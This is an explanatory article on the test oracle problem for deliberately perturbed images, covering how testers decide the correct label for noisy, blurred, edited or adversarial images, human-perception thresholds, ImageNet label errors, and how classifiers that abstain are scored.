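# The oracle problem for perturbed images: deciding what output is correct after an image has been deliberately changed

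## What a test oracle is and why a changed image lacks one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "goldfinch". Testers often change pictures on purpose, by adding noise or blur, painting something out, or having a generative model produce a variant, and then check how this affects the label. To call the new label wrong, the tester has to know the right one, which the change may have altered. A stop sign with a little noise added is plainly still a stop sign, but heavy blur may turn it into a grey smudge, and then it is hard to say what even a perfect classifier should return.

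A test oracle is a way to tell which output is correct for a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of work since 1978, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting such a procedure. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) name the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems in their technical report on the subject.

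### Testing without knowing the answer

The problem is older than image recognition, and the standard example comes from arithmetic. Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits. A tester enters 1.234 and has no independent source to check the result against. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 1.234 and compares the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, even though the tester still does not know the true value. A rule like this, for how the outputs for two related inputs should be related, is called a metamorphic relation.

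*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the returned path exists, but for a large network there is no practical way to check that it is the shortest. The tester can still run the program again with the start and destination swapped. If the links run both ways, the two distances must be equal.

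Such checks can accept wrong output. A broken program that returned 0 for every input would always pass the sine test. Barr and colleagues define two relevant terms by comparison with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The sine check is complete, since a correct program never fails it, but it is not sound.

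An unsound oracle allows missed failures, where the test passes although the output was wrong, while an incomplete one produces false alarms, where the test fails although the output was right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, argues that every real oracle can make both errors and that testers should treat oracles as useful but fallible aids.

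The claim that a stop sign with some noise on it is still a stop sign is an assumption about a particular picture and a particular amount of noise, not a theorem like the symmetry of the sine function. If the assumption is false, the test can report an error when the classifier made none.

### Why a classifier always answers

Testers of ordinary programs can also rely on preconditions, the conditions an input must meet before the program will work on it. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function for real numbers, which is supposed to raise an exception when called with a negative number. So even a bad input has a correct response that a tester can check for.

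In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) contrast ordinary software components with neural networks. An ordinary component's specification maps ℝⁿ, the set of all possible inputs of n numbers, to ℝᵐ ∪ {e}, where e is the error behaviour. The code typically checks whether the input is valid, then runs either its main logic or its error branch. A neural network usually maps ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ and has no counterpart to e.

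A classifier computes a score for each label on its list and outputs the label with the highest score, so it will assign a label to any array of numbers of the right shape. In the common design that *SINVAD* (2020) describes, the scores are probabilities that sum to 1 across the listed labels, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier shown a car will output an animal. Even a high score is weak evidence that the label is correct. *SINVAD* cites an example of an image resembling noise that a network classified as a cheetah with high confidence.

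Since the program has no precondition, Riccio and Tonella rely on people to supply one. They define a valid input as an image to which a person can confidently give some label from the task's list. The car is therefore invalid for the animal classifier. A heavily manipulated image of a dog can look quite unreal and still be valid, as long as people recognise an animal in it.

### The labelling function

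For unaltered images, the dataset serves as the oracle, because each image in it has a label that the tester can compare with the system's output. But a dataset has labels only for its own images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images of that size has nearly 1,900 digits. Most of them look like static, and nobody needs labels for them. But a perturbed image, made by changing a seed image from the dataset, usually shows something recognizable, so the tester needs a label for it. The dataset provides only the seed image's original label.

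Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the missing oracle as a function:

*O* : ℝᵈ → {1, …, C} ∪ {⊥}

Here d is the number of values in an image and C is the number of classes. *O* maps every image to its true class, or to ⊥ if the image cannot sensibly have one. For an image x in the dataset with label y, *O*(x) = y. A classifier f makes a mistake on a changed image x\* exactly when f(x\*) ≠ *O*(x\*).

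This definition is hard to fault but nearly useless as a test procedure, because nobody can write *O* down. Anyone who could turn it into a program would have a perfect classifier and no reason to build or test another. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", a description that fits image classifiers well. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same ideal, a function that models perfect human perception, but sets it aside because there are too many possible inputs and human labelling costs too much.

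People can still work out *O* for one picture at a time by looking at it. A perturbed image's judged label is the label that competent viewers give it as it now looks. If this matches the original label, the change was label-preserving. Some pictures are hard to label even by looking. *Comments on Sejnowski's "The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence"* (2020) raises the question of when a classifier should decide that a letter O has turned into a Q. It also describes marks that can be a B or a 13 depending on the symbols to either side, so no function of the image alone can give the right answer.

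### Three readings of "correct"

Writing *O* as a single function also obscures a choice about what counts as correct. The correct label may be the name of what was in front of the camera, the name of what a viewer can now see in the picture, or the output the surrounding system needs to act well. These are normally the same for a clear, unaltered photograph, so testers seldom have to choose.

Once someone alters an image, its original label may no longer be the correct output. For example, a tester could make three copies of a stop-sign photograph meant for a self-driving car: one with slight noise, one blurred until only grey is left, and one with the stop sign replaced by a speed-limit sign.

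| Reading of "correct" | Slight noise | Blurred to grey | Edited into a speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was photographed | stop sign | stop sign | stop sign |
| What a viewer can now see | stop sign | ⊥ | speed-limit sign |
| What the car needs | stop sign | a warning that the view is lost | depends on what the edit stands for |

A classifier that returned "stop sign" for the grey copy would be right about the road, but nothing in the picture would support that answer. A warning would probably serve the car better, since it could then slow down or fall back on a map. The output the car needs for the edited copy depends on the tester's purpose. If the edit imitates a vandal covering a real stop sign, the car ought to stop because traffic is still crossing ahead. The car needs the speed limit if the edit is only an easy way to get another picture of a speed-limit sign.

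Each reading has difficulties. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, so it is unclear what "what was photographed" refers to. They also object to defining correctness by human judgement. If a mistake meant departing from what people say, people could not make mistakes, and by definition no altered image could fool them. They instead count an image as misclassified if the output differs from the label people gave the clean original, and they assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class.

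In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human performance as the standard for correctness. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the system's either. They argue that because these systems take over tasks that people now do by eye, such as driving, the systems should perform at least as well as people do. They consider the needs of the surrounding system earlier, when they choose which changes to test, and keep only those that could lead to a hazard in real use.

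In 2020, these readings conflicted outside the laboratory. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read it as 85 and sped up. According to The Drive's *Here's what's really going on in that video of a Tesla*, the researchers had looked for alterations that would still let a person easily read 35. Mobileye replied, as CBS News reported, that the altered sign could mislead human drivers too. The two sides disagreed about the judged label, and showing the taped sign to enough people would do much to settle the dispute.

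Mobileye also said in its defence that it had designed the system to support a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* adds that Mobileye did not regard tricking the camera as an attack. These claims concern what the surrounding system needs, so a survey of what people see in the picture could not refute them.

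### Kinds of change, and what a tester can do

The readings diverge more for some kinds of change than for others. They diverge least for noise that an attacker computes from the network's parameters. In the best-known case, which Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, such noise makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The change to each pixel is less than 1/255 of the available range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Hardly anyone would say that the image no longer shows a panda.

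Corruptions imitate weather, lighting and camera faults. Hu and colleagues use eight, including defocus blur, frost, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. They illustrate them with eight pictures of cars that people easily recognise, but ResNet50, a widely used network, fails on three. The strength of a corruption is adjustable, and almost any corruption will make the object unrecognisable if it is strong enough.

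The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues compare two edits to a photograph of a goldfinch, one that replaces the bird with a pineapple and one that adds random noise. The total change, measured pixel by pixel, is exactly the same in both, but the bird is gone from the first and easy to see in the second. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) sorts edits by meaning instead. A feature is irrelevant to the task if changing it never changes the true label, and relevant if changing it sometimes does. To apply this distinction, someone must already know how changing the feature affects the true label.

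Generated variants differ most from the seed. Some of the tools that Riccio and Tonella describe convert an image into a short list of numbers, change one of them, and use a generative model to draw a new image from the altered list. Another tool redraws a handwritten digit as a set of curves and bends them. Variants from generative models can look realistic but still be very different from anything in the dataset. Newer work uses diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a method meant to produce an image that keeps its true label while the system's output changes. Whether a given image has kept its label again depends on *O*.

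Testers who cannot consult *O* use three substitutes. They can keep the original label and fail any other output, as *TestifAI* (2026) does for changes expected to preserve the true label. They can expect an error signal, meaning any output that declines to give a label, once the picture has become too degraded or too strange to classify. Or they can accept more than one output. For a half-blurred stop sign, both "stop sign" and ⊥ would then pass, and "speed-limit sign" would fail.

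## Keeping the original label

Testers who keep the original label assume that the change was label-preserving. They do so mostly because there are too many changed images to label by hand. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report results on its 50,000 validation images. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies each type of corruption to all of them at five strengths, which makes 250,000 test images per corruption, as described in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Each of these images inherits the label of its original. *TestifAI* includes a baseline that applies every setting of every perturbation to every image in a test set, and one of its test sets has 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs.

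*AegisBench* (2026) tests systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs. Its random choices depend only on the image's identifier, the corruption and the severity, so anyone can regenerate exactly the same test images. The corruptions change only how the scene looks, so the original boxes around the people stay valid. The exception is a ripple effect for floodwater, which shifts things by at most about 1.4 pixels in a 4,000-pixel frame.

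People can ignore many visual changes. A driver can read a stop sign in the rain, at dusk or through a dirty windscreen. However, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) cites a study of partly covered objects in which people's accuracy stayed high under mild to moderate covering, then fell towards chance. A tester who keeps the original label needs some way to keep changes below the level at which people's accuracy falls.

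### Close neighbours get the same label

The simplest way is to allow only small changes. Sun and colleagues call their version a "pragmatic compromise". Let X be a set of correctly labelled images and f(x) the label that the network gives to image x. A new image x′ passes the test if X contains some x for which

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ b and f(x′) = f(x)

The expression on the left is a distance between the two images, and b is the largest distance that still counts as close. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the images if one treats each image as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. Sun and colleagues would prefer to judge closeness by human perception, and use the distance as an approximation. They leave the choice of b to the tester because it depends on the problem.

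They tried this on ten small networks that read handwritten digits. Between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were close images with different labels, depending on the network and the search method. They also plotted the distances between the images in these pairs, so readers who find the bound too generous can see how many failures would remain under a stricter one.

Research on deliberate attacks uses a closely related formula, the robust error. In the form given by *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), with the notation slightly simplified, it is

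R(f, ε) = Pr[ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Here x is a randomly drawn image, y is its original label, δ is the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test may make. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 clean images, and each of 20 others can be changed within the budget so that the classifier mislabels it. Its robust error is then 25%. This is a worst-case measure because an image counts as an error if even one δ within the budget causes a wrong label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that the robust error is never lower than the ordinary error and equals it when ε = 0.

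The formula uses the same label y for every image within the perturbation budget. If one of those images now shows something else, a classifier that identifies it correctly counts as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues made such images from handwritten digits.

The closeness oracle and the robust error also differ from each other, since only the robust error uses the label y. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions of failure that researchers had often treated as one. In the notation used earlier, where *O* gives the true label of any image, they are:

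| Definition | The system fails if | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | no label at all |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ *O*(x) | the original label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ *O*(x′) | the judged label |

The closeness oracle uses prediction change, and the robust error uses the corrupted instance. The error region is the definition of a mistake given earlier. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that testers usually cannot measure it. All three agree if the system labelled the seed image correctly and the change preserved that label, since f(x), *O*(x) and *O*(x′) are then the same.

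*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes counting a perturbation against a classifier only if a reference classifier gives the same answer for the original and perturbed images. A good reference would remove the false alarms. But the tester would need the reference's answer for every perturbed image, and a perfectly reliable reference would itself be *O*.

### Relations whose expected output changes

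Prediction change amounts to the simplest metamorphic relation, in which the output should stay the same when the input is altered. This relation works even without a fixed list of labels. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies it to search engines that take a picture as the query. If an edit preserves the picture's meaning, the top results should still belong to the same category.

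Other changes do alter the correct output, but the tester can calculate how. An object detector returns a label for each object and a box around it. If the tester flips the image left to right, the label should stay the same but the box should move, as *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains. In an image W pixels wide, a box that ran from x₁ to x₂ should now run from W − x₂ to W − x₁. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) treats rotation the same way and scores a detector's boxes by how much they overlap with the expected ones.

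*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both sorts of relation to test traffic-light detectors. If m[i] is the detector's output on image i and τ is the change, then m[τ(i)] should equal m[i] when the change adds rain, snow, fog, lens flare, bad exposure or motion blur. When the change is to the lights themselves, m[τ(i)] should equal τ(m[i]), the old output with the same change applied. To turn a red light green, the tool cuts the light out, fills the hole, shifts the hue, turns the light upside down so that the red bulb's place is still at the top, and pastes it back. A detector that reported "stop" should now report "go", and a stop-left arrow should become a go-left arrow.

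The detectors' mean average precision, a standard score for both finding the right objects and placing the boxes well, fell by 39.8% on the altered images. Lu and colleagues judged 27.9% of their synthetic images to be unnatural but found that these had little effect on the models' performance.

Some relations specify even less about the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into a scene and requires only that the detector's results for everything else stay the same. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, require the result to stay similar when the tester replaces the background and to change when the tester removes the object. The second requirement catches a classifier that recognises a computer mouse by the desk around it, which a test that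 only checks that labels stay the same would miss. Across ten classifiers, more than 5.3% of the predictions that counted as correct relied on something other than the object.

The outputs for the original and changed images rarely match exactly, so the tester also has to decide how much difference to allow. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It leaves the thresholds to experts in the application. A violation also does not show which output is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which covers software that locates people's joints in images, notes that the system may be wrong about the original image, the modified one or both.

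Calculating the new output still relies on an assumption about what the picture shows. A flip turns a "left turn only" sign into a "right turn only" sign, so the label has to change too. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a road, which becomes unreadable when mirrored. The paper's test avoids this problem by mirroring a simplified map of the scene with no lettering.

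### How much change people tolerate

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see, so Hu and colleagues replaced "close" with a range of change that they measured on people. The settings of the image-editing software were also unsuitable as a measure, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. For example, brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but washes them out in a pale one.

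Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, combines two existing formulas for image quality. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite if a person could not see the change at all. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 if the change improves the image. Then

Δᵥ = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF > 1, and Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

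A score of 0 means no visible harm, and a score near 1 means that almost all the visual information is gone. One brightened car photograph scores 0.507, and one with defocus blur scores 0.985. The measure suits noise, blur and changes of colour or brightness, but not rotation or other changes of geometry.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, about 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. A burst of noise followed each picture to limit the brain's further processing of it. For each of eight types of change, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people labelled every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers for changed images and 40,000 for originals.

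They then sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse. They did this once for accuracy and once for how often people's answers stayed the same. The results for ImageNet photographs were:

| Change | Accuracy holds up to Δᵥ of | Answers stay the same up to Δᵥ of |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
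| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the worked example in the same paper has 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

Most of these limits are high and support the view that people ignore a lot of change to an image, but they come from a very easy question. Someone who can tell that a blurred shape is a car may not be able to tell whether it is a convertible or a sports car, which ImageNet labels separately. Hu and colleagues say that the data are specific to the task and the type of image. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny and already blurry, accuracy held only up to 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.94 on ImageNet.

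The limits are also averages. People as a group did about as well as before on images within the range, but some of those images may not have kept their labels.

### Staying correct and staying the same

Hu and colleagues use these limits to define two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the system to be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals, within the range where human accuracy holds. Checking this requires the true labels. Prediction-preservation requires the system to keep its answers as often as it does under the slightest changes, within the range where people's answers stay the same. This check needs no labels, so it can also be run on unlabelled images, such as those from a camera in use.

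A network can satisfy correctness-preservation but fail prediction-preservation, as a small example from Hu and colleagues shows. They gave the network ResNet50 three photographs and six brightened versions of them. It was right about one of the three originals and two of the six brightened images. Accuracy was one third in both cases, so correctness-preservation held. But the network kept its original answer for only five of the six brightened images, compared with all three of the least-changed ones, so prediction-preservation failed. The one answer that changed must have gone from one wrong label to another, or the accuracy would have changed too.

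The opposite case matters more in practice. If a system calls a bus a car in the clean photograph and still calls it a car in fog, in frost and at night, its prediction never changes, so a test that only compares predictions misses the failure every time.

Correctness-preservation can also miss a bad system, because it compares the system only with itself. On a test set where half the pictures contain cars, a program that always answers "no car" is right 50% of the time before and after any change, so it meets both requirements. A tester therefore also has to require good accuracy on clean images.

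To check a real network, Hu and colleagues drew 200 random batches of 50 photographs, made a changed copy of each within the permitted range, and compared the results. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. They wanted to be 95% confident that there was no fall, so they computed

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

This is above zero, so the network failed. It also failed prediction-preservation, with a gap of 0.0011. None of the 13 models passed with 95% confidence. ResNet50's estimated loss was smaller than the uncertainty about it, so the check neither ruled out a loss nor established one.

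The models ranked differently on the two requirements. One CIFAR-10 model came second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its answers the same. These scores are outdated, since all the models are from 2022 or earlier. The limits in the table describe people, so testers can still use them for similar photographs.

### When the seed's own label is wrong

In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) questioned whether the original label is right even for the original image. They ran four well-known networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found 2,269 for which none of the networks had the official label in its top five predictions. Some of these failures came from the dataset rather than the networks. For an image labelled "bucket", all four predicted "baseball" with full confidence, because a baseball was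 the more prominent object. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and the networks mixed them up 114 times. In one image labelled "kneepad", the standard cropping had left only a white patch.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set with trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. ImageNet-C reuses these images, so it has the same errors.

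A tester who collects failures will also collect these label errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to examine the unaltered images that classifiers get wrong. Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, compared with 28% among images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified. So the more models fail on a seed image, the more likely its label is wrong.

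Wrong labels affect ordinary accuracy tests as much as they affect tests on perturbed images, and comparing accuracy before and after a change cancels most of the damage. If 11% of the labels are wrong, a flawless classifier scores 89% on both the clean and the changed images, so the difference is correctly zero. Prediction-preservation, which compares the classifier's outputs before and after the change, does not use the labels. A tester who wants to check the seed labels needs to check each one only once, however many perturbed copies are made from that seed.

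Many testers also discard seeds that the system already gets wrong, which removes most of the bad labels but not all of them. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a suspension bridge with the official label "pier". If a classifier has learned to answer "pier" for this photograph but answers "suspension bridge" after a slight blur, the test fails even though the new answer is correct.

Relabelling helps, but it isn't a perfect standard. Guo compared the new labels with those from an earlier relabelling of the same images, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

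### How testers set the range now

Recent work still bases the range on human judgment, though often with a less laborious method. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, used three assessors, who increased each static effect until a person could no longer confidently tell from the image how to drive. It set the maximum strength just below that point and divided the range up to it into five equal levels. This criterion concerns the right driving action, which is what the car needs, but three people are a small sample for setting a limit.

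*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth, sets the strength of its corruptions with SSIM, a formula for the similarity of two images. The threshold is 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise. In a check with 14 user sessions, the version people chose as most "reasonably" corrupted matched these thresholds 87.14% of the time on average. This supports the thresholds as a description of moderate damage, but it is weaker evidence about whether the original labels still apply, because nobody had to say what the images showed.

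Other researchers measure recognition directly. For *LAION-C* (2025), 19 people sorted distorted images into 16 classes after viewing each for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Hu's experiment, extended that experiment to 14 corruptions, 16 classes and 7,718 participants. They compared people with networks over the whole range of Δᵥ, from 0 to 1, instead of using a single cut-off. For every corruption, human accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and faster after it. The turning point was at a Δᵥ of about 0.8 for several kinds of noise.

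The three best networks were more accurate than people on Gaussian noise once Δᵥ passed 0.85. Shen and colleagues score every answer against the original label, so the networks got credit for naming objects that most viewers could no longer make out. Whether those answers should count as correct depends on how the tester has defined "correct".

The number of distorted images that keep their original label depends heavily on the criterion. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed human answers for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four participants for each. If a tester keeps the original label only where people do not do significantly worse than on undistorted images, 7 combinations qualify. If people only have to do better than chance, 54 qualify. Most combinations fall between these two standards, and in those some viewers still see the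 object while others don't.

In the remaining 11, people did no better than guessing, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such images are less interesting for comparing people with machines. Hu and colleagues' requirements likewise apply only up to the limit of what people tolerate, and *PerturbationDrive* generates no static effects beyond that limit. A car's camera can still produce such an image, and a tester whose only rule is to keep the original label has no expected output for it.

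## Expecting an error signal

When a tester gives −4 to the square-root function described earlier, the test passes only if the function raises an exception. Returning any number, however plausible, is a fault, because the calling program would get no warning and would use the number in its next calculation.

Under the same rule, a tester should expect an error signal, ⊥, from a stop-sign photograph blurred to plain grey, because no label on the list describes what the picture now shows. The output "stop sign" would be a silent answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefit of an error signal with a home assistant that may have misheard whom its owner wants to text. The assistant can ask the owner when its confidence is low, but a confident mistake may send a private message to the wrong person.

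The comparison with software is weak in one respect. A program can check in one step whether a number is negative, and nobody disputes the result. But whether a photograph has become unreadable depends on what people can see in it, so someone has to establish that it has no judged label before the rule applies.

The classifier also needs a way to produce ⊥. One way is to reject any image whose highest score falls below a threshold. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) set such thresholds for handwritten digits so that a network rejects 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) train a second function alongside the classifier to decide whether the system should answer.

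### Permitting ⊥ and requiring it

A test can treat ⊥ in three ways:

| Rule for this image | Original label | Any other label | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ forbidden | pass | fail | fail |
| ⊥ permitted | pass | fail | pass |
| ⊥ required | fail | fail | pass |

The square-root test requires the error signal, whereas tests in research on attacks against image classifiers mostly just permit it, which makes them much weaker. A classifier passes if it rejects every perturbed image, or if it never rejects anything but happens to give the original label for a grey smudge. Requiring rejection (⊥) would catch the lucky guess, but it would also produce a false alarm whenever the image was still readable and the classifier labelled it correctly.

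Using the human data from Xu and colleagues, a tester could forbid ⊥ for the 7 combinations of distortion and strength that people handled well, require it for the 11 where they were only guessing, and permit it for the 47 in between. The study had few participants, though, so the results for those 11 are weak grounds for failing a system that names the object.

### Bird, bicycle or abstain

Brown and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI designed a contest around the permissive rule. Defenders would submit a model that takes any picture and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the model's code and parameters and look for a picture it labelled wrongly. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that attackers could submit any picture, not only slightly modified test images.

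That freedom meant there was often no original label to keep, so human judges would label each submission. A picture counted only if every judge chose the same label, either obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. The model could always abstain on an attacker's picture, but confidently giving the other label even once broke the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

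Because people had to look at every submission, the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. To stop defenders from winning with a model that always abstained, they required each model to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean photographs, and to answer them correctly.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles, chosen because people can do this reliably and ordinary networks already do it perfectly on unaltered photographs, so any failure would come from the attack. Under the rules, judges would throw out unreadable pictures, so a model would not be penalized for confidently calling a grey smudge a bicycle. The contest would therefore have tested whether a system makes confident mistakes about clear pictures, but not whether it abstains when a picture is unreadable.

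The organisers started with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. The contest's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page on GitHub lists the scores, with each model allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images. A standard network trained on ImageNet was right on 100% of the clean photographs but only 1.6% of those from one of the noise attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on the clean photographs, common corruptions and all three attacks.

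The main contest seems never to have opened. On the GitHub page, the organisers still say they are checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. A copy at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates that announcement to April 2020. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* listing, which was updated in December 2025. A similarly named event, the *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), was a separate project to find stronger attacks.

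So the perfect warm-up score is weak evidence about arbitrary pictures. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to work against the three fixed attacks but fail against others. Some users were also unsure about the judges' standard. The project's list of user questions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes requests for the criteria for "valid and unambiguous" and the definition of "occluded".

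### When rejection is free

The permissive rule can also take the form of an error rate. The ordinary robust error counts ⊥ as wrong, like any other output that differs from the original label y. The robust error with detection, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work by Florian Tramèr, does so only for the clean image:

R⊥(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} ]

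Suppose a classifier gets 4 of 100 clean images wrong. For 10 others, some change within the budget causes a wrong label. For another 30, some change causes a rejection but none causes a wrong label. The ordinary robust error is 44%, and the robust error with detection is 14%.

Chen and colleagues object that this puts no penalty on rejecting a perturbed image, however slight the change. A program could label the clean photographs correctly, reject anything that differed from them by even one shade in one pixel, and score a perfect 0%. In use, rejections have drawbacks. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in.

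Chen and colleagues found a real method that came close to this extreme. CCAT, short for confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches a network to be less confident about perturbed images and then rejects those with low confidence. They tested it on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps between black and white.

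The figure means that nearly every digit has a barely altered version that CCAT refuses to label. An attack has to search for these versions, so CCAT does not necessarily reject nearly every slightly noisy digit. This is still a serious weakness in a system exposed to deliberate attackers, since anyone who finds such changes can stop it from working. The figure could greatly overstate the problem if the only changes are random camera noise.

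The 75.50% also depends on how hard the tester searches for wrong labels. The attack from the original CCAT paper gave 85.30% on the same task. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a stronger attack lowered the score from 62.30% to 9.10%.

Tramèr had already given a theoretical reason to distrust high scores of this kind. According to the summary in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), anyone with a strong classifier that can reject inputs can convert it into a strong one that never rejects, though the conversion takes an impractical amount of computing. If a very high score with rejection is accurate, then an equally surprising classifier without rejection must also exist. Often the likelier explanation for the score is that the test was too weak.

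Palumbo and colleagues report 73.9% for their method on CIFAR-10, where rejecting a perturbed image counts as a success, and call it a significant improvement on an earlier 66.6%. The earlier figure comes from a test in which a classifier had to name the object every time, so some of the gain may come from the easier rule.

### Charging for a rejection

An obvious remedy is to penalize each rejection. Kato and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong label at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at a fixed value c between 0 and ½. If c were 0, the system could reject everything without penalty. If c were ½ or more, it would have no reason to reject, because in a two-class task even random guessing has an average penalty of only ½. But a fixed penalty makes rejecting a clean photograph as bad as rejecting a badly damaged one.

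Chen and colleagues make the cost fall, or at least not rise, as the change grows. If r is the size of the change, their two examples are:

Step cost: 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

Ramp cost: (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

The tester chooses α₀, a number between 0 and 1, to set the point up to which a rejection counts as a full error. In the ramp function, a larger t makes the penalty for rejection fall faster. Under both functions, rejecting a clean image counts as a full error.

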